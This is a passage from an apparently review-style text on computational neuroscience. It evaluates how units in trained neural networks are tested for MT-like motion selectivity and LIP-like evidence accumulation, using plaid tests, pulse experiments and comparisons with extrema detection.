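At full coherence, unit A scores 1 − 14/30, or 0.53, unit B scores 0, and unit C scores 0.29. Another common version of the index divides the difference between the two responses by their sum, which gives 0.36 for A. A cut-off is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

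The index needs only two directions of motion, but they must lie close to the neuron's preferred axis. According to *A simpler primate brain*, an account of the marmoset's visual system, 80–90% of MT neurons are clearly direction selective, and their response to a drifting pattern of stripes falls to half its peak about 33 degrees from the preferred direction. If the tuning curve is bell-shaped, the response 60 degrees away is only about a tenth of the peak. An experimenter who tested only leftward and rightward motion would therefore miss many direction-selective neurons. Britten and colleagues avoided this by moving the dots along each neuron's preferred axis.

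A full tuning curve plots the response to directions around the full circle, usually 12 or 16 of them. The Wispinski task has only two directions, so it can't produce one. Researchers could show the trained agents more directions, but training didn't require their filters to cover the ones in between.

The task also has only one dot speed, and speed tuning takes more care to measure. Experimenters often use a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. Its speed is its temporal frequency (stripes passing a point per second) divided by its spatial frequency (stripes per degree of visual angle). Suppose a neuron responds best to one stripe per degree at four stripes per second, a speed of 4 degrees per second. If the stripes are made half as wide, the neuron will respond best at eight stripes per second if it is tuned to speed, but still at four if it is tuned to temporal frequency.

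*Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity* (Zaharia, Goris and colleagues, 2019) measured this adjustment in monkeys on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means a perfect shift. V1 neurons averaged 0.05 and MT neurons 0.36. In the example, the typical MT neuron's preferred rate would move from four stripes per second to about five. A unit with perfect speed tuning would therefore be unusual for MT.

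In *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured full direction tuning curves in a network trained on unlabelled video clips of human actions. The network learned to give similar outputs to two clips from the same video and different outputs to clips from different videos. A second training goal pushed neighbouring units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond alike. They chose the MT-like layer by its position in the network, tested it with gratings drifting in 16 directions at one speed, and compared the results with published values for macaques.

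| Measure | Network | Macaque MT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction-selective units or neurons | 72% | About 80% |
| Median DSI | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Median circular variance | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Tuning width derived from circular variance | 93° | 91° |

Circular variance is 0 for a unit that responds to only one direction and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all directions. The last two rows are one match, because the width is the circular variance converted into degrees. Curves of different shapes can also have the same circular variance. The network's average curve has a main peak 68 degrees wide at half its height and a bump about 0.3 times as high at the opposite direction.

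Gu and colleagues tried several weights for the goal of making neighbouring units alike, and the table gives the figures for the weight they call optimal. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that choice. Even so, the units are clearly direction selective, which the regression on coherence can't establish for the Wispinski units.

### The plaid test

Many V1 neurons are also direction selective, so sharp direction tuning alone doesn't make a unit MT-like. MT differs from V1 in that some of its neurons signal an object's direction of motion regardless of the orientation of its edges. This is difficult for a neuron that responds to only a small part of the image. Through a small window, a long edge always appears to move at right angles to itself, whichever way the object is moving.

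The standard test uses a plaid, two gratings laid over each other and drifting in different directions. People see a single pattern, and *Pattern Motion Processing by MT Neurons* explains that it moves in the same direction as the points where the stripes cross. Suppose one grating drifts 60 degrees clockwise of rightward and the other 60 degrees anticlockwise. The plaid moves right, although neither grating does. A pattern-selective neuron that prefers rightward motion responds strongly. A component-selective neuron with the same preference responds weakly. It responds most strongly when the plaid moves 60 degrees to either side of rightward, because one of the gratings then drifts right.

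Experimenters measure a neuron's tuning curve for single gratings and use it to make two predictions for plaids. The pattern prediction is the grating curve unchanged. The component prediction is the sum of two copies of the curve, shifted in opposite directions by half the angle between the plaid's two gratings. Experimenters then correlate the neuron's actual plaid responses with each prediction.

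The two predictions often resemble each other, especially if the neuron has broad tuning, so a high correlation with one may just reflect a match with the other. A partial correlation removes the overlap:

R_p = (r_p − r_c × r_cp) / √((1 − r_c²)(1 − r_cp²))

Here r_p is the correlation between the responses and the pattern prediction, r_c is the correlation with the component prediction, and r_cp is the correlation between the two predictions. Swapping r_p and r_c gives R_c, the partial correlation for the component prediction.

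For a unit with r_p = 0.8, r_c = 0.5 and r_cp = 0.3, the numerator of R_p is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.91) = 0.826, so R_p is about 0.79. The numerator of R_c is 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.91) = 0.572, so R_c is about 0.45.

Zaharia and colleagues convert both values to Z-scores, which account for the number of directions tested. They classify a neuron as pattern-selective if Z_p exceeds Z_c by more than 1.28, as component-selective if Z_c exceeds Z_p by more than 1.28, and as intermediate otherwise. The usual conversion is Z = √(n − 3) × arctanh(R), where n is the number of directions. With 12 directions, the example unit has Z_p = 3.19 and Z_c = 1.47, a difference of 1.72, so it is pattern-selective. With only eight directions, the same correlations would put it almost exactly on the threshold.

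The cut-off divides a continuum, and MT neurons occur all along it. Zaharia and colleagues tested 112 MT neurons and 21 V1 neurons with plaids, and compared two models of their selectivity. In one, a neuron combines signals consistent with a single velocity, while in the other it has separate preferences for direction, spatial frequency and temporal frequency. The two models fitted MT responses to single gratings equally well on average, but responses to plaids favoured the velocity model for 86% of the pattern-selective neurons. A network tested only with gratings, like that of Gu and colleagues, could therefore match MT's tuning curves and still lack what distinguishes MT from V1.

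A unit can also pass the plaid test without combining separate motion signals. In *Truly pattern*, Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2023) simulated simple filters made of light and dark bands and gradually made the bands shorter and wider. With long bands, the response to a 120-degree plaid had two peaks, as a component cell's does. As the bands became blobs, the peaks broadened and merged into one, which made the filter look pattern-selective.

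Matteucci and colleagues tested whether pattern cells in rat visual cortex were just blobby filters. They estimated each cell's filter from its responses to noise movies and used it to predict the cell's responses to gratings and plaids. Based on the predicted responses, none of the 17 pattern cells in this analysis was still classified as a pattern cell, whereas most of the 58 component cells kept their classification. The pattern cells were therefore probably doing something that a simple filter can't. Pattern selectivity also isn't unique to primate MT, since 6% of the direction-selective cells in the rats' V1 had it.

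In an artificial network, this check is easier because the filters can be read from the weights. It would be particularly useful for the Wispinski units. Each sums copies of one small filter at different positions, but a true pattern cell, according to Matteucci and colleagues, combines local detectors with different preferred directions. If one of these units passed the plaid test, a blobby filter would be the first explanation to check.

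Matteucci and colleagues ran the same tests on DorsalNet, a six-layer network trained to estimate a virtual agent's movement from its visual input. DorsalNet contained both component and pattern units. Nobody had trained it on plaids or specified which units should respond to which direction. Its several layers allow it to combine different motion signals.

### MotionNet and the problem of imposed tuning

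Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a much smaller network, MotionNet, to identify the direction and speed of a moving image. They made six-frame sequences by sliding a 32 × 32 pixel window across natural photographs in eight directions and at eight speeds. The first layer had 128 filters, which they compared with V1. Its output went to the network's "MT", which had 64 units, one for each combination of direction and speed. After training, MotionNet identified the right combination in about 80% of new sequences, compared with 1.56% expected by chance.

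MotionNet's V1 units were component-selective in the plaid test, and its MT units were pattern-selective. The second result is less impressive than it appears, because the MT units were the network's outputs. Each was trained to respond when a photograph moved at a particular velocity, whatever the orientation of the edges in it, which is very close to the definition of pattern selectivity. The network was not trained on plaids, so it did generalise, but its designers had chosen in advance which velocity each MT unit would prefer.

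In MotionNet, MT units that preferred fast motion had narrower direction tuning curves than those that preferred slow motion. Rideaux and Welchman looked for the same relation in existing recordings from 48 macaque MT neurons and found it (correlation −0.45, p = 0.001). They attribute it to the fact that neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to look alike. If an image moves only a little between frames, the sequence looks much the same whichever way it moves, so a unit tuned to slow motion also responds to nearby directions. This match is more persuasive than the plaid result because nobody built the relation into the network and the recordings might not have shown it.

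Training also shaped the V1 filters. More of them preferred horizontal or vertical motion than diagonal motion, even though all eight directions were equally common in training. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees and trained a new network, its filters preferred diagonal motion instead. The bias came from the edges in the photographs, which suggests that an animal's preferences for particular directions needn't reflect how often it sees motion in those directions.

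### What changed when the MT units were free

Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, removed the constraint in a new network, MotionNet_xy, whose MT units have no assigned direction or speed. The network has 64 filters in its V1 layer and 64 units in its MT layer, followed by two outputs, for horizontal and vertical velocity. They again trained it on sequences made by sliding photographs, now in any direction and at any speed between 0.8 and 3.8 pixels per frame. On new sequences, the outputs had a correlation of 0.89 with the true horizontal velocity and 0.93 with the true vertical velocity.

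After the change, the MT layer contained a mixture of component and pattern units, while the V1 layer remained component-selective. This is much closer to the macaque data than the 2020 result, in which every MT unit was pattern-selective. The MT layer also contained both units tuned to speed and units with separate preferences for spatial and temporal frequency, as in macaques.

Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the mixture of component and pattern units helps the network estimate velocity. The component units had narrower curves for gratings and the pattern units had narrower curves for plaids, so a layer with both could handle simple and complex images. However, in the published equations, the MT layer is a plain weighted sum of V1 activity, and each output is a plain weighted sum of MT activity, so the network could have calculated the same outputs directly from V1. If the equations are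 complete, the task doesn't determine how the computation is divided among the 64 units, and the mixture may result more from the training procedure than from any benefit for accuracy. The results do come from ten separately trained networks, so they aren't specific to one network.

Physiologists had proposed that MT neurons tuned to slow motion receive input mainly from V1 neurons that prefer high spatial and low temporal frequencies, and that MT neurons tuned to fast motion receive input mainly from those with the opposite preferences. This is very hard to check in a brain, but Rideaux and Welchman could test it in their network because they had access to every weight. They matched each V1 unit to the MT unit it excited most strongly, then divided the MT units into a slow half and a fast half. As proposed, the V1 units feeding the slow half preferred higher spatial frequencies and lower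 temporal frequencies.

Another prediction has less support from recordings in monkeys. In MotionNet_xy, the more pattern-selective an MT unit was, the more it was tuned to speed (correlation 0.72). An earlier study of macaques found no such relation, but Rideaux and Welchman think its neurons may have covered too small a range of speed selectivity to reveal it. In recordings by Zaharia and colleagues, more pattern-selective cells fitted the velocity model better with plaids (correlation 0.34), but not with single gratings. So some link may exist in monkeys, though it looks much weaker than in the network.

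### Reverse-phi motion

Illusions can test for responses that a network's designers are unlikely to have built in by accident. In reverse-phi motion, dots step in one direction and switch contrast at the same time, for example from white to black. People usually see them move the opposite way, and the preferred directions of V1 and MT neurons reverse as well. Rideaux and Welchman tested MotionNet_xy with five white dots that took one step and turned black against a grey background. The units in both layers reversed their preferred directions, although the network had been trained only on ordinary motion.

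The reversal follows from how the filters work. A filter for rightward motion has light and dark regions that shift right from frame to frame. If a white dot steps right and turns black, it lands on a light region, and the response drops. In a filter for leftward motion, a dark region is more likely to be in that position, so the response rises. A unit that responded to the dots' positions but ignored their contrast would not reverse, so the test is useful for finding out how a unit detects motion. The test can't show whether a unit is more like MT or V1, because neurons in both areas reverse.

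The network also misjudged the speed of reverse-phi motion, overestimating slow steps and underestimating fast ones. Rideaux and Welchman cite some evidence of the same errors in people but say the effect needs more direct testing.

They also tried ordinary random dots. Across the MT units, activity at 50% coherence closely followed the average of activity at 0% and 100% (correlation 0.99). Pooling would produce this result, since half the dots contribute as signal and half as noise. The Wispinski units pool in a similar way, by summing over a display with few dots. If such a unit responds at all differently to dots that move together and dots redrawn at random, its mean activity will change almost linearly with coherence, and it will pass the regression test even if it has very little else in common with an MT neuron.

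### Networks tested against natural video

Gratings, plaids and dots have an advantage over natural video because motion is their only cue to direction. In a film, the way a car faces often shows where it is going. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that the direction of motion in natural clips could be decoded from video-trained networks, but that decoding fell to chance when the appearance of the objects was removed and only the motion was left. Decoding from neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area for recognising objects, remained accurate. The comparison doesn't involve MT, but it is a good reason to test a video-trained network with dots before calling any of its units motion-selective.

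Still images can cause similar confusion. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) examined a model that predicts human brain scans from the features of a video-trained network. The researchers adjusted still images to maximize the predicted MT response and got streaks and converging lines, like those in a photograph of something moving fast. Human MT also responds to pictures that imply motion, so the result could reflect a real resemblance. But the researchers couldn't distinguish a preference for motion from a preference for streaks using still images alone.

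*STSBench* instead measures how well a network predicts the responses of individual neurons. It uses recordings from 2,244 neurons in MT and the neighbouring area MST, made while two monkeys watched natural video clips lasting 200 milliseconds. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's features to the responses to one set of clips, then tested the prediction on 40 others. In a network trained to recognise human actions, the early layers predicted the neurons better than the later ones. This fits the view that MT represents fairly simple properties of motion. It also suggests that position alone is a poor basis for choosing the MT-like layer.

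Networks trained directly on the neurons' responses predicted those responses more accurately than the action-recognition network, a network trained to estimate self-motion and a bank of hand-built motion filters. They had an advantage because they were trained only to predict these neurons, but the gap shows that the other models do not capture part of how the neurons respond. Accuracy improved with depth up to five layers. In the one-layer version, 10 of the 32 learned filters resembled the drifting stripes of the standard model of MT. Others responded to rotation or to light switching on and off, and many were sensitive to colour. A test with black-and-white gratings, plaids or dots moving in straight lines would not reveal any of these other properties.

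## Testing units for LIP-like accumulation

The activity of an LIP-like unit should depend on all the motion shown so far, whereas an MT-like unit only has to follow the motion currently on the screen. A test for LIP-like accumulation therefore has to track a unit's activity over time. Wispinski and colleagues report that 72.9% of the recurrent units in their agents accumulate evidence as LIP neurons do, but their criterion covers such a short part of the trial that a unit with no memory could also meet it.

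### Three signs in trial averages

Physiologists check whether an LIP neuron's average activity builds up faster at higher motion coherence, reaches a common level at the response, and continues after the motion stops.

The slope should increase with coherence because stronger motion adds more to the total at each moment. Experimenters measure the slope after the initial dip and exclude the last moments before the saccade, when the eye movement affects firing. Averaging across trials can still make sudden jumps look like a ramp, and only single-trial tests can rule this out.

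Activity that reaches the same level at every response is consistent with a decision threshold. But a unit that only triggers the response would also show this, so it is weak evidence of accumulation unless the activity builds up gradually beforehand.

Activity that continues after the motion ends distinguishes an LIP neuron from an MT neuron, which loses its input when the dots disappear. But remembering a choice doesn't require adding up evidence. Wong, Huk and colleagues simulated two groups of LIP neurons that each excite themselves and suppress the other in *Neural circuit dynamics underlying accumulation of time-varying evidence during perceptual decision making*. Once the input stops, the circuit can stay in either of two self-sustaining states, which preserve the choice but not how much evidence there was for it.

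Lasting activity may not be necessary for a decision signal either. *Decision-making signals in the primate parietal cortex*, a 2012 thesis from the University of Texas, describes recordings from any LIP neuron with a response field, whether or not it kept firing in a memory task. Cells without lasting activity also carried decision signals. The thesis also reports a signal that was weaker for stronger motion, whichever way the dots moved. A search for units that ramp towards one choice would therefore miss some of what LIP neurons do during the task.

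### The rule for the recurrent units

The Wispinski count uses only the build-up slope, measured as the change in each LSTM unit's activity between motion onset and the first full step of dot motion. The researchers regressed this change on coherence, using the same two regressions as for the MT-like units. On average over ten agents, 3.6% of the units were selective for leftward motion only, 3.3% for rightward motion only, 66.0% for both and 27.1% for neither.

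Wispinski and colleagues don't give the window in milliseconds, but the design of the display determines it. Nothing on the screen depends on coherence until the first displacement, which appears in the fourth frame, 50 milliseconds after motion onset. The agents used for the count process each frame three times, so the window probably ends between 50 and 61 milliseconds after onset. By then, the LSTM layer has received information about only one displacement, at most three times.

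The agents have no sensory delays, so it is reasonable to use an earlier window for them than for monkeys, but this window contains only one sample of evidence. The results are also very close to those for the MT-like units, of which 63.3% were selective for both directions and 25.0% for neither. One would expect this if most LSTM units were simply passing on their input at this early stage.

The label "both" is as ambiguous here as it was for the MT-like units. The supplement shows an LSTM unit with this label whose activity changes in the same way for leftward and rightward motion.

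### One sample and ten samples

Suppose a unit starts at zero and each sample contributes k × C on average, where C is coherence and k is the unit's sensitivity. A momentary unit reports only the latest sample, so its average activity is always kC. A perfect accumulator adds each sample to its total and reaches nkC after n samples. A leaky accumulator keeps a fraction λ of its total at each step:

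y(n) = λ × y(n − 1) + kC

Adding up what remains of all the samples gives its average activity after n of them:

y(n) = kC × (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0, this is the momentary unit, and as λ approaches 1, it becomes the perfect accumulator. The table gives the change in activity as a multiple of kC.

| Samples | Momentary | Leaky, λ = 0.5 | Leaky, λ = 0.9 | Perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
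| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 |

After one sample, all four units have changed by the same amount, so a regression on coherence cannot distinguish them, even if its p-value is very small. After ten samples, the perfect accumulator has changed ten times as much as the momentary unit.

A measurement after ten samples isn't enough by itself, because k varies from unit to unit. A momentary unit with k = 10 would match a perfect accumulator with k = 1. Dividing the regression slope after ten samples by the slope after one removes k, leaving 1 for the momentary unit, 2.0 and 6.5 for the leaky ones, and 10 for the perfect accumulator. In the agents' display, the tenth displacement appears 200 milliseconds after motion onset, so the second measurement would come 150 milliseconds after the first. (In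 the faster agents, both should come from the last of the three passes through a frame, because a unit that adds up its input counts each displacement three times.)

The output of an LSTM unit can make a perfect accumulator look leaky, because the tanh function flattens large values. If the memory grows 10-fold, from 0.2 to 2.0, and the output gate stays the same, the output grows only about 5-fold, from 0.20 to 0.96 times the gate value. Researchers can avoid this by reading the memory directly.

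A longer window can also bias the sample of trials. The agents answer sooner when the motion is strong, and the dots disappear when they answer. At high coherence, the trials still running after 200 milliseconds may be unusual ones in which noise delayed the decision. This may be why Wispinski and colleagues chose a short window, though they don't give a reason. One solution is to ignore the agent's answer, leave the dots on and enter "wait" as its previous action, so that every trial lasts long enough.

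### Longer ramps and a falling threshold

Wispinski and colleagues also have evidence for accumulation besides the count. They plotted an example LSTM unit's average activity from motion onset to the median response time, and the activity for different coherences and directions diverged throughout that period. When they aligned activity to the response instead, some units appeared to reach or exceed a threshold. The pattern was most consistent with a threshold that falls during the trial.

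A falling threshold makes sense for an agent that doesn't know the coherence in advance. If the accumulated evidence is still near zero after a long wait, the motion is probably weak and watching longer will improve accuracy only slightly. Discounting also reduces the value of the reward at every step, so the agent does better to answer on weaker evidence.

However, a falling threshold also makes it harder to test whether activity reaches a common level. Activity at the response should be the same at every coherence if the threshold is fixed, but lower for weak motion if it falls, because those responses come later. Researchers could therefore explain many different patterns by choosing a suitable rate of decline. A stricter test would compare responses made at the same time after motion onset. If a threshold ends the decision, activity in those trials should be the same at every coherence.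 Wispinski and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The architecture limits where a falling threshold could come from. In Wispinski and colleagues' tests, the agent always takes the most probable action, and the layers after the LSTM have no memory. The same pattern of LSTM outputs therefore always leads to the same action, so the boundary between waiting and answering is fixed for the LSTM layer as a whole. If one unit's threshold seems to fall, other units must be changing during the trial, perhaps tracking elapsed time.

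The researchers also trained agents with an ordinary, memoryless layer in place of the LSTM. When activity was aligned to the response, an example unit from that layer changed only on the last step before the agent answered, whereas the example LSTM unit built up gradually. This is much better evidence of accumulation than the count, because it covers many samples and includes a network that can't accumulate. But each plot shows one unit from one agent, so the plots don't show how common gradual build-up is. Wispinski and colleagues do not say how many units in the memoryless layer would pass their selectivity rule, but many might, since the rule doesn't require memory.

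### Motion pulses

Huk and Shadlen (2005) tested for accumulation by briefly changing the evidence and measuring how long the effect lasted. As Wong and colleagues describe the experiment, a weak pulse of motion appeared in the background for 100 milliseconds while a monkey judged the random dots. The pulse moved in either the same direction as the dots or the opposite direction, and it began 100, 150, 211, 287 or 392 milliseconds after motion onset. The monkeys had learned to ignore the background.

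The pulses affected the monkeys' decisions anyway. A pulse in the direction of the dots made correct choices more common and faster, and a pulse in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. On average, a pulse shifted choices about as much as changing the coherence of the dots by 1.6 percentage points. LIP firing shifted in the direction of the pulse, and the shift lasted several hundred milliseconds, much longer than the pulse. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* also reports that 100-millisecond pulses, shown at random times on half of the trials, influenced choices and response times.

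A momentary unit would respond to the pulse and then return to normal. An accumulator would keep the difference, and what happens to that difference depends on the kind of accumulator. Wong and colleagues work this out for a pulse of strength p that starts at time T and lasts for a time D. If a researcher measures the effect at a later time t, a perfect accumulator still has all of it:

Effect = p × D

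In a leaky accumulator with time constant τ, the effect fades:

Effect = p × τ × e^((T − t)/τ) × (e^(D/τ) − 1)

In an unstable accumulator, the total reinforces itself, so the effect grows:

Effect = p × τ × e^((t − T)/τ) × (1 − e^(−D/τ))

The table applies these formulas to a 100-millisecond pulse, with its effect measured 600 milliseconds after motion onset and τ set to 500 milliseconds. An effect of 1 means the unit has kept exactly what the pulse added.

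| Accumulator | Pulse at 100 ms | Pulse at 400 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unstable | 2.46 | 1.35 |

In the monkeys, later pulses had weaker effects on both firing and choices. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence against a leak and for a circuit that reinforces its own activity. But a decision threshold can also make later pulses less effective, even if accumulation is perfect, because a pulse that arrives after the decision can't change it. Wong and colleagues' simulated circuit and a drift-diffusion model both reproduced the average effects of the pulses.

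To separate these explanations, they proposed showing two pulses in a row, early enough that few decisions would have been made. Two equal pulses in opposite directions should cancel out in a perfect accumulator, but in the simulated circuit the first pulse determines the direction of the net effect.

### Running the pulse test on a unit

The pulse test is easier to run on an artificial network than on a monkey. A trained agent that always takes the most probable action has no randomness of its own, so a researcher can show it the same dots twice, once with a pulse and once without. Any difference in a unit's activity must come from the pulse.

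In the Wispinski display, the simplest pulse test starts from 0% coherence. During the pulse, which lasts six frames, or 100 milliseconds, each dot has a 10% chance of stepping to the right. The computer uses the same random numbers for the displays with and without the pulse, so they differ during those six frames and become identical again as soon as the pulse ends. Three frames later, the last altered frame leaves the agent's four-frame input. From then on, the MT-like units must have the same activity for both displays, and any remaining difference in an LSTM unit is a memory of the pulse.

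The display has only seven dots per frame, so a 10% pulse changes the movement of about four dots in total, and the researcher needs many pairs of trials or a stronger pulse. The agent should also keep watching after it would normally have answered, because dropping the trials in which it had already answered would remove those in which the pulse had the greatest effect. Measuring the LSTM memory is again better than measuring the output, because the effect of late pulses would look small in an output already close to its limit.

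Repeating the test with different onset times would show whether the effect in each unit fades, stays constant or grows. This would replace the one-sample rule with a direct measurement of how long a unit keeps evidence. Wispinski and colleagues do not report a pulse experiment.

### A network that judges noisy digits

Units with LIP-like ramps also appear in networks that were not trained on moving dots. In *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, Quax and van Gerven (2018) used images of handwritten digits. They replaced up to 97% of the pixels with random values and drew new noise at every time step. The noise level takes the place of motion coherence. At each step, the agent could choose one of two digits or keep viewing the image, for up to 50 steps. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

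The agent took more looks when the images were noisier. Quax and van Gerven used k-means clustering to sort its recurrent units into four groups with similar activity over time. Activity in one group rose when the image showed the first digit and fell when it showed the second, and another group did the opposite. Activity in both groups changed faster when there was less noise. The researchers call this activity "remarkably similar" to recordings from LIP.

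Activity in a third group dropped sharply once the digit appeared and answers could earn a reward. A fourth group was more active when the noise was high, regardless of the digit. Quax and van Gerven suggest that this group represents uncertainty and helps the agent decide whether to look again. Its activity resembles the signal in the Texas thesis that weakened as motion in either direction got stronger, although Quax and van Gerven do not make this comparison.

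The similarity to LIP was judged by eye from plots of group averages, which don't show how many individual units ramp. The behaviour also differed, as the agent took longer over correct choices than errors, whereas the monkeys in the reaction-time experiment took longer over errors. Quax and van Gerven point out that people under pressure to answer quickly can show the same pattern as the agent.

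Other results in the paper are better evidence of accumulation. In networks trained with supervised learning, extra time steps improved accuracy when the noise changed from step to step, but not when the same noisy image was repeated. The researchers also measured how much the image at each step influenced the reward-trained agent's final choice, by comparing the average images shown before the two choices. The influence was constant over time, as it would be for a perfect accumulator, though extrema detection can sometimes produce the same pattern. A leaky accumulator would have given more weight to recent images, and an unstable one to early images.

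The equations make it unlikely that each unit accumulates by itself. At every step, a unit directly carries over at most half of its previous activity. With nothing else to sustain that activity, the unit would accumulate no better than the leaky accumulator with λ = 0.5, which stops growing after a few samples. Longer accumulation must depend on the weighted connections through which units feed activity back to one another and to themselves, so a researcher who tested a unit in isolation could miss this accumulation.

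Quax and van Gerven found no drift towards a fixed threshold, which they attribute to the agent drawing each action at random according to its output probabilities. If the probability of answering stayed at 20% per step, the agent would have a 67% chance of answering within five steps without anything reaching a threshold. The Wispinski agents also drew their actions at random during training, but took the most probable action when tested. Whether a network appears to have a threshold can therefore depend on how it selects actions during testing.

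### Learned and built-in accumulation

The digit network and the Wispinski agents both had to extract the evidence from images. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song et al. (2017) instead gave recurrent networks two noisy numbers, each representing the evidence for one choice. The difference between the numbers stood in for coherence. The networks therefore didn't have to extract the evidence, as MT does, and only had to combine it over time.

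Individual units developed ramps that depended on signed coherence, and the networks became more accurate when the evidence lasted longer. Song et al. also trained networks on a reaction-time version without setting a threshold. A decision ended when the network selected "left" or "right", so the network had to learn how long to wait. On related tasks that required ignoring irrelevant evidence, combining sight and sound, or remembering a frequency, they report that the networks share "many, but not all" features of the animal recordings. The units have internal noise, so a pulse test would require averaging over repeated trials, as it does in monkeys.

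*How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories* (Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2015) describes networks with accumulation built into some of the units. Its learning method, AuGMEnT, trains a network with ordinary units, which respond to the current input, and memory units, which add each new input to a running total. The memory units are perfect accumulators before any training, apart from a final function that limits their output, and training determines what they add up.

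Rombouts and colleagues tested this network on a decision task in which four symbols appear one after another. Each symbol has a weight that favours either the red target or the green one. If the weights sum to W, the chance that the reward is at the red target is 10^W / (1 + 10^W), so the targets are equally likely when W is 0, and red is correct 91% of the time when W is 1. The targets also swap sides from trial to trial, so the network has to combine the evidence for a colour with that colour's position. Of 100 networks, each with only three ordinary units and four memory units, 99 learned the task.

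The activity of the memory units followed the logarithm of the odds that one target was the rewarded one, as in LIP recordings from monkeys doing the same task. The designers had built in the adding, so the ramps themselves are not a discovery. The networks learned how much each symbol should count, and their connection weights closely followed the true weights of the symbols. Because an experimenter knows the value of every symbol, each one works like a motion pulse of known strength.

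Rombouts and colleagues let the memory units receive signals only when a stimulus appeared or disappeared. When they also connected the units to steady inputs, learning became less stable, because even a weak constant input added up to a ramp. A unit that ramps may therefore be adding up something other than evidence. To count as accumulated evidence, the ramp has to change with the strength and direction of the evidence over many samples.

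## Ruling out other strategies that look like accumulation

A subject that doesn't add up evidence can still answer faster and more accurately when the motion is stronger. Activity averaged across trials can also ramp smoothly even when it jumps on single trials. Finding ramping units in a network that behaves like a monkey is therefore not enough to show that the network accumulates evidence.

### Waiting for one strong sample

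In extrema detection, the observer compares each sample of evidence with an upper and a lower threshold and answers as soon as one sample passes either of them. The observer ignores all the other samples and adds nothing up.

Suppose the samples have a mean of 0.5 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are +2 and −2. A sample lands above +2 with probability 0.0668 and below −2 with probability 0.0062. The chance that the first sample to pass a threshold points the right way is:

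0.0668 / (0.0668 + 0.0062) = 0.915

An observer who had to answer from one sample at a fixed time would be right 69% of the time. The improvement to about 92% comes entirely from being selective about which sample to use. The selective observer waits for about 14 samples on average, whereas an observer who added up samples would reach the same accuracy with eight.

The table keeps the thresholds at ±2 and varies the mean, which plays the role of coherence.

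| Mean of each sample | Correct, one fixed sample | Correct, extrema detection | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 22 samples |
| 0.25 | 60% | 77% | 19 samples |
| 0.5 | 69% | 92% | 14 samples |
| 1 | 84% | 99% | 6 samples |

Stronger evidence makes this observer both faster and more accurate, just as stronger motion does for the monkeys.

*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) used simulations of the usual versions of the task to compare extrema detection with perfect accumulation and a "snapshot" strategy, which uses a single sample from a random moment. When every trial lasted one second, all three strategies produced similar accuracy curves. A 100-millisecond pulse of extra evidence also had about the same effect on choices whenever it came, which researchers often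 take as a sign of perfect accumulation. Extrema detection can produce this result if its thresholds are so high that a sample is almost as likely to pass one late in the trial as early.

Longer viewing also improves an extrema detector's accuracy. The observer guesses if no sample passes a threshold before the dots disappear, which happens less often on longer trials. In the example with a mean of 0.5, accuracy rises from 63% after five samples to 82% after 20.

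In the reaction-time version, the snapshot strategy fails because the timing of its sample doesn't depend on coherence, but extrema detection remains viable. When Stine and colleagues fitted extrema detection to average reaction times, it predicted accuracy as well as the drift-diffusion model did, whichever of the two had generated the data. So the drift-diffusion model's success in predicting the accuracy of Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys is weaker evidence for accumulation than it appears. Full reaction-time distributions can distinguish the strategies, but only with a lot of data. With 100 trials at each motion strength and direction, 63 of 200 simulated data sets gave no strong evidence for either strategy, compared with only one when there were 1,000 trials.

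### Telling the strategies apart from behaviour

Extrema detection can imitate accumulation only if each sample is much clearer. It also implies that the decision takes up less of the reaction time, so sensory and motor delays must account for 50 to 150 milliseconds more. Stine and colleagues used both differences in an experiment with six people. Each person did some blocks in which the computer chose a random viewing time for each trial and others in which they could answer at any time. The clarity of the samples should be the same in both kinds of block. In a further block, every dot moved together and the participants answered as fast as they could, which gave an estimate of the delays.

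With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every participant. It required samples four to seven times as clear as accumulation did, and still predicted lower accuracy than people achieved given their reaction times. Perfect accumulation explained three participants' data well. A leaky accumulator with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds fit the data of two others, and no model explained the sixth participant's. So most participants accumulated evidence, but not all of them did so perfectly.

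Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, used experiments in which the researchers had set the strength of every sample. In one, two monkeys watched seven pulses of motion per trial and reported the overall direction. Suppose the pulses were +1, +2, +1, −5, +2, +1 and +1. The total is +3, so an accumulator should choose the positive direction, but an extrema detector would probably choose the negative direction because of the −5. The total and the strongest pulse pointed in opposite directions on almost 3,700 trials, and the monkeys chose the direction of the total on most of them.

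They also plotted choices against the evidence from the first three pulses and the last four. If the monkey adds the two together, strong late evidence can cancel equally strong early evidence for the other choice. All combinations with the same total then lead to the same choice probability and form a straight diagonal line on the plot. A monkey that used only one part of each trial would produce curved lines. The lines were nearly straight for one monkey and less clear for the other. Nine people who judged the tilt of striped patterns and five rats that compared the loudness of two sounds also behaved more like accumulators than like either alternative.

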